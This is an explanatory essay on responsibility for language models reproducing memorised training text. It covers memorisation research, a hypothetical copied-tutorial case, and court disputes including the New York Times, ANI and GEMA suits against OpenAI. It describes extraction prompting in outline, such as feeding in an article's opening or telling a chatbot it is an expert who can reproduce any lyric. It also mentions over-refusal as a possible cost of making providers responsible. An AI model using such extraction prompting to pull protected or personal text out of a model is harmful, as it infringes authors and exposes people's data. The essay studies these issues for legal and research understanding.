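# Responsibility for preventing AI models from reproducing private training data

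## How models copy, who is involved, and what "responsible" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models by training them on an enormous quantity of existing writing. Most of their output is newly worded, but occasionally a model produces a paragraph, a set of instructions or a block of code that matches existing text word for word. This can happen to a person who asked for something original and doesn't know the text already exists.

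The best-known dispute over such copying began on December 27, 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles and would reproduce the rest of an article almost verbatim when given the opening. OpenAI replied that prompting the models this way was misuse and "not typical or allowed user activity". Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) object in *The Files Are in the Computer* that such a reply treats the prompt as the source of the copying, although the text was already in the model. The exchange did not settle who should prevent copying when nobody is trying to cause it.

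Users can do little checking of their own because companies do not disclose the training data of most commercial models, so outsiders cannot inspect or search it. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) call this data "private" in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. Much of it comes from the open web, and even a tutorial that anyone can read online is private in this sense once it enters an undisclosed training set. "Private" can also describe information about a person, such as a phone number or a medical history, which may appear in a training set that is open to everyone. From here on, "private training data" means undisclosed training data, and "personal data" means information about people.

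### From next-word prediction to whole passages

The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The computation uses the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. During training, the software takes a passage of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the real token gets a higher probability next time. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably produce "time".

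A model uses this same procedure to produce a stock phrase or a page by a particular author. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of one half, the chance of generating the whole passage is about one in a million billion. If training raises each probability to 0.99, the chance is about 60 percent. The model can reproduce the passage without storing a file of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that the weights hold statistical relationships between pieces of text, and that for some works those relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce the work.

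In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested for memorization by giving a model the first part of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produced the rest exactly when the software always picked the most probable token. In their example, a training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model produces it when given the first four words. They ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of models with a public training set, and asked for the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words. The version with 1.3 billion weights completed 40 percent of the passages. A GPT-2 model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection, completed about 6 percent, mostly number sequences and common phrases, so good guessing explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's result. The 40 percent is not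 an estimate of how much of its training data a model retains, because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with repeated text.

They did so because repetition strongly affects memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025), a paper introducing a dataset for studying memorisation, calls this effect the most widely corroborated result in the field. The cleanest evidence comes from *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models from scratch and inserted chosen passages at random anywhere from zero to 256 times. More repeats produced stronger memorisation, but the same passages repeated the same number of times were memorised less by a model trained on 500 billion tokens than by one trained on 100 billion. When the team inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had lost them.

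Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at whether each adjustment of a model's weights favoured a given passage or worked against it. For memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data, the adjustments made for other texts kept working against the passage. Later training was overwriting it, and each new occurrence repaired it. Memorised passages with five or fewer occurrences met little of this interference, on average, which would explain how models retain them without such repair. The evidence is fairly thin (32 passages to a group, with updates simulated from saved versions of the models), but it fits an older warning from Carlini and colleagues that removing duplicates will not prevent every leak. An author whose page appears on the web only once still faces some risk,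 though less than one whose page has spread to hundreds of sites.

Larger models memorise more of their training data. In the GPT-Neo tests, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages the model completed by 19 percentage points. In the *Hubble* experiment, the model with 8 billion weights memorised text after fewer repeats than the one with 1 billion. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 research survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, still listed the reason as an open question. Eichin and colleagues partly answer it with their finding that larger models forget less of what they have taken in.

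### Memorisation, reproduction, extraction and retrieval

*Memorisation* happens in the model during training, before any user has typed anything. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model by any means. Lemley and Cooper call the word an unfortunate choice because it suggests a student cramming for an exam, whereas the technical term doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

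*Reproduction* occurs when a model's output matches text from its training data, whether or not the user intended it. (Cooper and Grimmelmann call this regurgitation.) *Extraction* is deliberately causing reproduction, which both plaintiffs in copyright suits and researchers do to gather evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) extracted substantial parts of at least some books from models whose weights anyone can download. A determined person has an advantage over a casual user because prompting with a longer opening recovers more text. The largest GPT-Neo model in the Carlini tests completed 33 percent of the sampled passages when given 50 tokens of opening text and 65 percent when given 450. A memorised passage may never appear in ordinary use.

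Models sometimes reproduce training text in reply to an ordinary request, which Aerni and colleagues call *non-adversarial reproduction*. Responsibility is hard to assign in these cases because no one tricked the model into copying. This kind of reproduction is also the hardest to identify with certainty, because a short match may be a coincidence or a common phrase.

Many assistants can also copy through *retrieval*, in which they fetch documents while answering and may pass text from them straight into the answer without having memorised it. In January 2026 the New York Times published a review of the novel *Watching Over Her* by the freelance critic Alex Preston that contained material from an earlier Guardian review. According to The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied*, Preston's AI tool had taken the passages from the web. Neither Preston nor the paper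 noticed until a reader wrote in, as TheWrap reported in *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. Retrieved and memorised copying look the same to a reader, but they differ in what someone could have done about them, because a tool that fetches a page can record its address, while a model that generates a memorised passage from its weights supplies no such record.

Courts have split on whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a "copy" in the legal sense. Lemley and Cooper report that a Munich court found in 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) finds "substantial conceptual ambiguity" in how the technical notion of memorisation relates to copyright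 law. Evidence that a model has memorised a work does not by itself establish that anyone has broken the law.

### The tutorial case and the people in it

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a small company needs a tutorial on setting up server software. The employee types a one-line request into another firm's writing app, whose built-in assistant runs on a model from a large AI company and has no web search. The answer contains a long passage of configuration code and explanation that matches an existing web page word for word. The app gives no warning, and the company puts the tutorial on its website. At that point, nobody involved knows that part of it is someone else's work.

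Something close to this case happened in an experiment when Aerni and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to write a tutorial on setting up Nginx, a widely used web server program. The reply included 1,024 consecutive characters that already existed online, and a match that long is rare for an ordinary request. That text was a configuration file, and tutorials are full of boilerplate that many people write the same way. The invented passage is more awkward because it includes an author's own explanations.

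The *provider* is the organisation that trains the model and offers it to others. It alone can search the training data. It also decides what goes into that data, how many duplicates remain and how training runs, and these decisions can strongly affect memorisation. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models, found no verbatim recall of test passages after up to 128 exposures, using a training method that leaves selected tokens out of the loss calculation. If the provider hosts the model, it can also check answers before they leave its servers. But nobody can read memorised passages directly from the weights, so even the provider has to find them by prompting the model. It also doesn't normally learn what happens to an answer, such as whether the tutorial stayed in the employee's notes.

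The *application developer*, here the firm behind the writing app, builds a product on someone else's model. It chooses the model, writes the standing instructions that accompany each request, and decides whether to turn on web search or check answers against known text. It can see the requests and answers that pass through its product. It has no more access to the provider's training data than the employee has.

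The *end user* prompts the model and may publish the result. In the tutorial case, the term covers both the employee and the company, except where the difference between them matters. They control the wording of the request and, most importantly, the decision to publish. They see a fluent answer with no sign of where any of it came from. They could paste sentences from it into a search engine, which would help if the original page is still online and indexed.

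The fourth party is the *author* of the existing page or, where the copied text contains personal data, the person it describes. The author could recognise the passage immediately but is the least likely to see it in time. Once the page is in a training set, the author has almost no control over what happens next.

Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the making and use of a generative system into eight stages, from the writing of the original works through data collection, training and deployment to the user's prompt. In practice, different organisations may handle different stages, and one company may fill two roles, as OpenAI does when it offers its own model in its own app.

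### Four questions inside one word

Several people could truthfully be called responsible for the copied tutorial, each in a different sense. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word, which *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014) lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* separates six concepts and uses the distinctions to diagnose common disputes. For copied text, four questions matter most: who caused the copy, who was able to prevent it, who had a duty to take precautions, and who has to pay.

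Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient for the result. By that test, the provider's training run is a cause of the published tutorial. So are the app, the employee's request, the company's decision to publish, and the author's decision to put the original page online. Since the test includes even the person whose work was copied, it cannot determine who should have acted differently.

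Fewer parties qualify as responsible if they must have been able to prevent the copy. Here, being able to prevent it means having practical power over the event, unlike Hart's "capacity", which refers to mental powers such as understanding and self-control. Who had that power depends on the event. The provider had the most power over whether the passage appeared in the answer. The company had complete power over whether it appeared on the website, but no reason to keep it off, because nothing about the text looked borrowed.

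A duty to take precautions comes with a role, and being able to take them is not enough to create it. A search engine firm could probably match the tutorial to the original page within seconds, yet hardly anyone would say it owes the author that service. Ability does limit duty, however. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be practically achievable given the bearer's capabilities and support, and they give the example of a driver who cannot realistically be expected to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle. Likewise, the employee could not realistically compare the answer with the provider's training data, but could run a web search before publishing. Much of the disagreement about copying concerns this third question, and blame largely depends on it too, because when nobody knew of the copy, the natural complaint is that somebody should have checked.

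A party may have to pay for harm that it did not cause or could not easily have prevented. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible, or answerable for what another party did, without having contributed to the harm. The author of the copied page would probably complain first to the company, whose name is on the website, although the company was poorly placed to recognise the passage. If the provider has granted the company an indemnity, a promise to bear another party's legal costs and damages, the provider may end up paying for a publication it had no say in.

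## The case that users are responsible for what they request and publish

Some people argue that the duty to prevent copying falls on the person who asks for a text and then uses it. To them, making a provider pay for a publication it had no say in is like making a photocopier company pay for what a customer copied. They usually make this argument as a defence when an author sues a provider, so the best-known versions concern people who were trying to make a model copy. The argument is harder to apply to someone who wasn't, such as an employee who only wanted a server tutorial.

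### A request, a purpose and a general-purpose tool

A model produces nothing until someone prompts it, so a memorised web page can stay in its weights for years without taking any readers from its author. The economist Tyler Cowen made this point with a joke that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote. If you measure a toothpick finely enough, convert the length to binary digits and turn those into English, you can find the day's lead article from the New York Times. Nobody would sue the toothpick company, because it was the reader who extracted the article.

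In the toothpick joke, the reader supplies the information. A 500-word article has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 binary digits at eight per character. To find it on the toothpick, the reader would have to know which 24,000 digits to look for, and so would already need the article. The Times used prompts that ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model supplied hundreds of words that were not in the prompt. Cowen's argument works for a prompt that already contains the text it retrieves, but not for a short prompt that returns a long passage.

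The user also knows how they intend to use the answer, which the provider cannot see. A request for a page of a novel might come from a critic who will quote two lines with credit, a teacher who suspects a student of plagiarism, or someone who plans to sell the page as original work. Their prompts can look the same, and only the user decides whether to publish the answer. *ANI v OpenAI*, an April 2026 post about a lawsuit by an Indian news agency, assigns responsibility on this basis, arguing that most verbatim copying results from adversarial prompting (prompting designed to force the copy out), that a user who publishes the result may be liable, and that the developer is not. Publishers already hold their writers responsible in much the same way. The New York Times, for example, dropped Alex Preston over passages that an AI tool had copied.

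The remaining premise is that toolmakers should not have to check everything their customers do with a tool. A photocopier can copy a whole novel, yet hardly anyone thinks its manufacturer should inspect every page that customers copy. A manufacturer with that duty would have to build a machine that refuses many lawful jobs, such as people copying their own letters. Language models have at least as many lawful uses, and a provider responsible for every sentence its model produced would presumably make the model refuse far more requests.

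Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison with copying machines. A video recorder works equally well on any programme, whereas a model is better at producing some outputs than others, and these may include text it has memorised. A photocopier also contains no text until the customer supplies it. The worry about overcautious tools is still a reasonable argument for limiting what providers must do about their users' choices, but it is a weaker argument against a duty concerning text that the providers themselves put into training.

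### OpenAI's argument from misuse

In January 2024, OpenAI responded to the Times by calling the newspaper's prompting misuse. It suggested that the Times had either instructed the model to regurgitate articles or picked its examples from many attempts, and said that this kind of use was no substitute for the newspaper. The National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT in a way that infringes anyone's rights. OpenAI has since made a similar argument in India, where its counsel called regurgitation "a rare glitch" that the company was actively addressing, according to the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026). A policy group that joined the case on OpenAI's side went further and attributed such copying to "manipulation of the system by the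 user alone".

The point about substitution is good, because someone who pastes in several paragraphs of an article to get the rest usually has the article already. Few people would cancel a subscription to read the news this way. The point about many attempts is weaker. A model that had not memorised an article would have practically no chance of matching hundreds of its words, however often someone tried, although picking the best of many attempts can make copying look more common than it is. Even if copying is as rare as OpenAI says, its rarity doesn't settle who should prevent it.

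Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that people expect secure systems to withstand hostile use. A bank cannot excuse a break-in by pointing out that its website forbids break-ins. The thief is guilty, but the bank may also have failed its customers. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it said in the same January 2024 statement that it was making its systems more resistant to "adversarial attacks to regurgitate training data". Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a model has some probability of producing a memorised text for any user, whatever the user's intentions. They list measures a system's creator might take, including refusing certain prompts, checking outputs against a database of copyrighted works, and retraining the model.

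The comparison with security has limits, because nobody expects a bank to withstand every attack. A provider might fairly claim to have done enough if extraction takes thousands of attempts and a copy of the opening pages. How much protection is enough remains an open question, but a ban in the terms of use provides little by itself. The misuse argument also does not apply to the tutorial, because the employee did not attack anything.

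### Volition and intent in American copyright law

US copyright law separates direct liability, for one's own infringing act, from secondary liability, for contributing to or profiting from someone else's. Both kinds of liability offer support for the view that users are responsible.

Courts require "some element of volition or causation" for direct liability, a phrase from the 1995 decision *Netcom*. According to the National Law Review, the *Netcom* court held that an internet service provider did not directly infringe when its system automatically stored material that a user had posted. *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) involved a cable company whose customers could record programmes on the company's servers. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found it "seems clear" that volition comes from the person who presses the button, not from whoever makes,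 maintains or owns the machine. A chatbot user presses the button by sending a prompt, so on this reasoning the user makes the copy.

But unlike the cable customer, who chose which programme to record, the employee did not choose any web page. The National Law Review article cites the US Copyright Office's comparison of prompting a model to hiring an artist and giving general instructions. The Office was discussing who can own the copyright in AI output, but the comparison may also matter for infringement. If users control the output too little to own it, they may also control it too little to count as having copied anything. The copyright holder has a better argument that the user acted with volition if the prompt was designed to elicit the wording of a particular work. As of March 2026, no court had directly decided whether an end user is liable for a model's infringing output.

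A court might find that neither the employee nor the provider supplied the volition for the copy on the employee's screen, because the employee did not choose the text and the provider's software ran automatically. Responsibility for the copy on the company's website is easier to assign, because publishing the text was the company's deliberate act, wherever the words came from.

*Cox v. Sony* is now the main authority on secondary liability. Sony sued Cox, an internet service provider, because Cox's subscribers were infringing copyrights over its network. Over about two years, a monitoring firm working for Sony sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' connections, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). A jury awarded $1 billion. An appeals court upheld the finding of contributory liability, reasoning that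 it is culpable to supply a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on March 25, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough to show intent.

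A general writing assistant whose provider forbids infringement probably fits neither description. An author would therefore struggle to hold the provider liable for contributing to a user's infringement, even if the provider knew that its model sometimes copies. *Cox* strongly supports this legal version of the premise about general-purpose tools.

The decision leaves other routes open, however. The Court did not consider vicarious liability, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* points out. That form of liability depends on having supervisory control over the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. Justice Sotomayor argued in a concurring opinion for keeping a broader test, under which a material contribution to infringement can be enough. (The lawyers' association behind AIPLA's *Supreme Court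 Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) had urged a similar position on the Court.)

More importantly, Cox was a conduit for files that its subscribers had chosen, whereas a model can return a passage that nobody selected. The *Cox* ruling limits a company's liability for what its users do, but it does not decide whether a provider itself infringes copyright when its model generates the copy.

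### Liable without knowing

The company in the tutorial case could be liable even though nobody there had seen the original page. Copyright infringement in the United States is a strict liability tort, so an author does not have to prove that the infringer knew about the copying or was careless. The author must still prove copying, since two people can write the same sentence independently. A court could find copying even though the company had never heard of the page. The National Law Review article cites a 1978 appeals court ruling under which a defendant may be liable for copying from a third party who had copied from the plaintiff. Here the model's output would stand in for the third party's copy.

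Indian law makes a related distinction. Section 51 of the Copyright Act, which the Delhi High Court quotes in full, provides a defence for a person who, for profit, lets others use a place for infringing communication, if that person did not know and had no reasonable ground to believe that it was infringing. The section contains no such exception for people who do the copying themselves. Under both approaches, an innocent publisher can be in a worse legal position than a business that only provided the means.

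Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant could have avoided the harm, so a publisher's liability for a copy doesn't show that the publisher could have avoided it. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith usually has to give it back, but that doesn't mean they should have recognised it as stolen. The rule settles which of two innocent people bears the loss. There are reasonable arguments for placing the loss on the publisher, who benefited from the text and whose state of mind would be hard for the author to prove.

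Strict liability can still help prevent copying if it gives publishers a reason to check for it, but the benefit depends on what they can check. A company that knows it may have to pay will search the web for suspicious passages, keep records, or look for a supplier that offers an indemnity. It cannot search the provider's training data, however large the potential damages, so beyond a certain point more liability makes publishing more expensive without making copying less likely.

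### What the New York court is deciding

The Times's suit is now part of *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. In April 2025 a federal panel sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and the plaintiffs now include several newspapers, the publisher Ziff Davis and a proposed class of book authors. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on November 6 the judge approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, or arguments from outsiders to the case. The motions were still pending in mid-November.

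The main question before Stein is whether training models on copyrighted works is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. A ruling on that would not necessarily decide who is responsible for a copied output. According to Sag's *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the US Department of Justice asked the court on September 1 to treat training as fair use and to consider separately any infringing outputs the model later produces. Under that approach, OpenAI could win on training and still face claims over particular answers. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, organises its brief around training, licensing markets and pirated sources, with no heading about copied outputs.

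Outputs still matter to whether training is fair use, which depends partly on whether the copying was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose and did not simply replace the original. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) formally supports neither side but argues that training is highly transformative. He says that courts should measure transformativeness "by outputs under realistic conditions". If Stein accepts that standard, it would presumably help OpenAI by giving less weight to articles that the Times extracted with long openings, but accidental copying in reply to an ordinary request for a tutorial would still count in full.

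Adversarial tests could still be useful evidence under that standard, depending on their results. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about the Llama models, Meta's expert used prompts designed to force copying and could not get more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. If a determined attack recovers so little, ordinary users of the same model are unlikely to get more. An attack that succeeds, as the one by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did with some books, shows that the text is in the model but not how often an ordinary user would see it.

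### The Delhi decision on outputs

On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using the work of ANI, an Indian news agency, while ANI's suit continues. The court examined ChatGPT's outputs. ANI had offered nine examples of alleged copying, and its counsel concentrated at the hearing on one, which involved an interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra. ANI had asked ChatGPT what she told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, and ChatGPT answered largely in its own words. ANI then typed "Please try to tell me exactly what she said", and ChatGPT gave a quotation with some commentary.

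The judge held that the word "exactly" made the second prompt adversarial. That seems too broad. The judge borrowed a definition of adversarial prompts as carefully designed inputs that manipulate a model's output, but a reader who asks for someone's exact words usually just wants an accurate quotation. If such a request counts as an attack, the view that users are responsible can excuse the provider for copying in reply to people who were only being careful. The label made little difference to the outcome here, because the judge found that the answer did not substantially reproduce ANI's article even with the prompt, and that any copyright in the quoted words probably belonged to Chopra's mother.

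The examples were also poor evidence of memorisation. ANI published the articles in August and September 2024, but the models' training had ended by April 2024, so ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles from the web. The judge distinguished the Munich ruling on song lyrics partly because ordinary prompts had produced the copies there, and the Munich court had rejected the argument that users were responsible.

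The judge found no substantial copying, so did not need to decide whether OpenAI or the user would have been responsible for it. The policy group supporting OpenAI told the court that the user alone would be to blame, but Adarsh Ramanujan, one of two independent advisers to the court, argued that communicating memorised text to the public would infringe even if the memorisation was inadvertent. The judgment leaves memorisation for trial. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* says the output claim "failed on the evidence, not as a rule". ANI has appealed, and the High Court issued notice on the appeal on September 15 (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*). So far, the case supports the user-responsibility view with a sympathetic account of adversarial prompting, but without a ruling that users are responsible.

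### Two prompts

A user might ask a chatbot for the full text of a recent poem, naming the poem and the poet, and then post the answer on a blog. The view that users are responsible fits this case well, because the user chose the text, knew that someone else had written it, and could have decided not to post it. The provider might still have a duty to refuse the request, for the reasons Cooper and Grimmelmann give, but that would not make the user any less responsible.

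A user can name a work without asking for a copy of it. Another user might request a summary of the same poem and receive four lines of it word for word, without quotation marks. The provider would struggle to call that request misuse. But much of a user's ability to prevent copying comes from knowing which work to check, and this user can compare the summary with the poem and find the copied lines in a minute.

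The employee who types a one-line request for a server tutorial doesn't know where to look for the source of the copied text. The request prompted the answer, but nothing in it selected the page that was copied. The comparison with a photocopier fails for this reason, because a photocopier's user chooses the page. The employee knows that the tutorial is for the company's website, but that doesn't help identify the author.

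Under the user view, the company still has some responsibility for its decision to publish. The National Law Review article advises treating AI output like any other work of uncertain origin, which includes screening it for similarity to existing works before publication and keeping a record of the prompts. Searching the web for a few distinctive sentences would take the company several minutes. If a search would have found the original page and nobody ran one, the author has a fair complaint against the company. If the company searches and finds nothing, its record of prompts shows only that the employee asked for a tutorial.

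A defender of the user view could answer that the company could always have avoided copying by not publishing the model's text. That is true, and it may even be good advice for a book or an advertising campaign. But as a general rule, users would have to give up one of the main uses that providers sell these models for, to avoid a fault that users did not introduce and often cannot find.

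## The case that model providers are responsible

Unlike the employee, the provider put the copied passage into the model and can search the training data for it. Some people hold the provider responsible mainly because it introduced the text, others because it is best placed to find and stop a copy. These reasons usually support the same conclusion, but if a provider publishes its training data, others can search it too, which may weaken the second reason without affecting the first.

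### The argument from undisclosed data

Aerni and colleagues argue that "model providers may ultimately be responsible" for preventing copying in ordinary use, because the training data of most commercial models is private, which makes it hard for users and application developers to detect copies. Their experiments showed that popular chatbots copy from the web in reply to ordinary requests, which counts against OpenAI's claim that copying is mostly the result of misuse.

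The conclusion is cautious, and the same discussion includes precautions for other parties. Users who want original text may have to ask for it explicitly, and check by hand where copying would be a serious problem. Application developers may need to filter what they show their customers, and programmers should watch for licensing problems in generated code. The paper compares this to hallucination, where a model fluently states false things and users also have to check the output. "Ultimately" therefore seems to mean that the provider is responsible for any copying that remains after everyone else has taken reasonable care.

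The argument assumes that duties go to whoever is able to carry them out, but the paper does not state or defend this premise. Without it, the conclusion that the provider should prevent copying does not follow, even if only the provider can reliably detect a copy.

### Does duty follow ability?

The premise fits many ordinary cases. A restaurant's cooks know what is in the sauce and the diner doesn't, so most people expect the restaurant to warn a diner about nuts. But ability alone can't be enough, since a search engine firm could also match the tutorial to its source and owes the author nothing. The restaurant differs because it made the sauce and sold it. A better premise would be that whoever creates a risk for others and profits from it should control it as far as they can. The provider is then responsible because it decided to train on the page, and its ability to search its data affects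 how much it must do.

Publishing the training data is a good test of the two premises. GPT-Neo's training set is public, so an employee who used that model could in principle search it for sentences from the tutorial. Publication would move much of the duty to the employee if duty simply followed ability, but the provider would keep the duty if it follows from creating the risk. I think publication would shift some of the duty to people who can use the data, such as a large application developer, and leave the rest with the provider. A diner who ignores a clear warning about nuts deserves some of the blame, but a training set of many millions of documents is not a clear warning, and few employees have the tools to search one.

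A provider that keeps its training data secret has weaker grounds to object to being held responsible, because it chose the secrecy. It may have good commercial reasons for that choice, but it can't easily argue that users should have checked for themselves when it withheld the information they needed.

If a duty requires the ability to carry it out, providers also cannot have a duty to prevent every copy, because nobody knows how to do that. Aerni and colleagues saw Google's Gemini 1.5 return a "RECITATION" error in some cases and OpenAI's models sometimes stop mid-sentence, but they conclude that such mechanisms cannot catch everything. OpenAI told a Munich court that training cannot be undone and that no known method makes a model unlearn a particular text.

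One argument for holding providers responsible is that they can always leave a work out of the training data or pay for a licence. Leaving works out has a drawback, because models need a great deal of text, and a company using a model faces a similar drawback if it avoids copying by not publishing the model's text. But the provider is in the better position to prevent copying because it can know which works it is using, whereas the company's employee can't buy a licence for a page they don't know exists.

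### The cheapest way to avoid a copy

The economics of accident law offers another argument for holding providers responsible. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A simple way to do this is to make the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider, pay for it, regardless of blame. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

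Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in 10,000 contains a copied passage long enough to trouble its author, and that a user needs five minutes to check an answer. Finding each copied passage would take users about 830 hours of checking, and they would still miss passages whose original page had gone offline. Even if one answer in 100 contained such a passage, finding each one would take more than eight hours. A provider, by contrast, can index its training data once and have software compare every answer with the index. It can also remove duplicates from the data before training, which lowers the risk for everyone who uses the model.

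The least-cost avoider depends on the case. When a blogger asks for a recent poem by name, it is the user, who can easily avoid the harm by not posting the poem. It is the provider mainly for copies that nobody asked for. Some copies aren't worth preventing. If a hundred people have already written the same few lines of server configuration, blocking those lines would annoy users without protecting anyone.

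The argument also works only if the provider bears the cost. If the company in the tutorial case pays the author and cannot recover the money from the provider, the provider has little reason to build the index, however cheap it would be.

### Nine song lyrics in Munich

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) has given the fullest legal statement so far of the view that model providers are responsible. GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The court ruled on November 11, 2025, and Bavaria's official database lists the judgment as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

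Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had used short questions to ask GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o for the lyrics of a named song, then its chorus, then its first and second verses. Neither searched the web, so the words must have come from the models. The answers contained mistakes and some invented verses, but for five songs they reproduced so much of the text that the court had no doubt. For the other four it relied on shorter passages, including a 25-word chorus from "36 Grad" and 15 words from "Männer".

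OpenAI argued that the user alone makes such a copy, because the prompt starts the process and determines the content of the answer. It said the operator doesn't know what the model will generate until it has done so. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by telling the custom chatbots that they were experts who could reproduce any song lyric correctly and completely.

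OpenAI submitted a riddle to show how far a user can steer a model. It consisted of 13 small tasks, each with a one-word answer. One task asked for six times six as a number. Another asked for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team (Neuer, which also means "new"). Strung together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court accepted that users can provoke an output, but thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's few plain questions looked nothing like it. The riddle works much like Cowen's toothpick, because its author had to feed in the lyrics a word at a time, whereas GEMA's lawyers only had to give a title.

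### Why the court held the operator responsible

The court held that the models themselves contained infringing copies of the lyrics, a point on which an English court took the opposite view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It also held that the answers infringed, and there it had to decide whether OpenAI or the user was responsible.

Under German case law, the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about, which courts determine using *Tatherrschaft* (control over the act), a concept from criminal law. The court held that OpenAI had this control because it selected the lyrics as training data, designed the architecture, trained the models on the lyrics and ran the finished models. The prompts were simple and dictated none of the wording. In the court's view, users did not become the makers of the copies just by entering prompts that triggered them.

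This is nearly the reverse of the American reasoning in *Cartoon Network*, where the volition came from the person who pressed the button. German courts have similarly treated users of online radio recorders as the makers of the recordings. The Munich court distinguished those cases by saying that OpenAI's models are not recording devices. Cooper and Grimmelmann make a similar reply to the comparison with copying machines.

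OpenAI also asked for the more lenient treatment given to search engines and online platforms, but the court refused. Because platforms are intermediaries, they are liable for what their users upload only under extra conditions, such as playing a central and deliberate role. OpenAI was giving the public access to the contents of its own models, so the court saw no need for extra conditions. It added that OpenAI would have met them anyway. OpenAI had known about memorisation since 2021 at the latest, when researchers, one of them an OpenAI employee, published a study that extracted training text from GPT-2. For the same reason, the court found OpenAI at least negligent.

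*Cox* does not conflict with this, because Cox was answering for its subscribers' acts and the Munich court treated the copying as OpenAI's own.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and the revenue from that use, and to pay damages, with the amount still to be set. It dismissed a separate claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes. OpenAI had asked for at least six months to comply, but the court granted no grace period because GEMA had sent a warning letter a year earlier and OpenAI itself estimated that training a new model would take six months.

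The ruling is not final. It was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. A Hungarian court has also referred related questions to the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google*.

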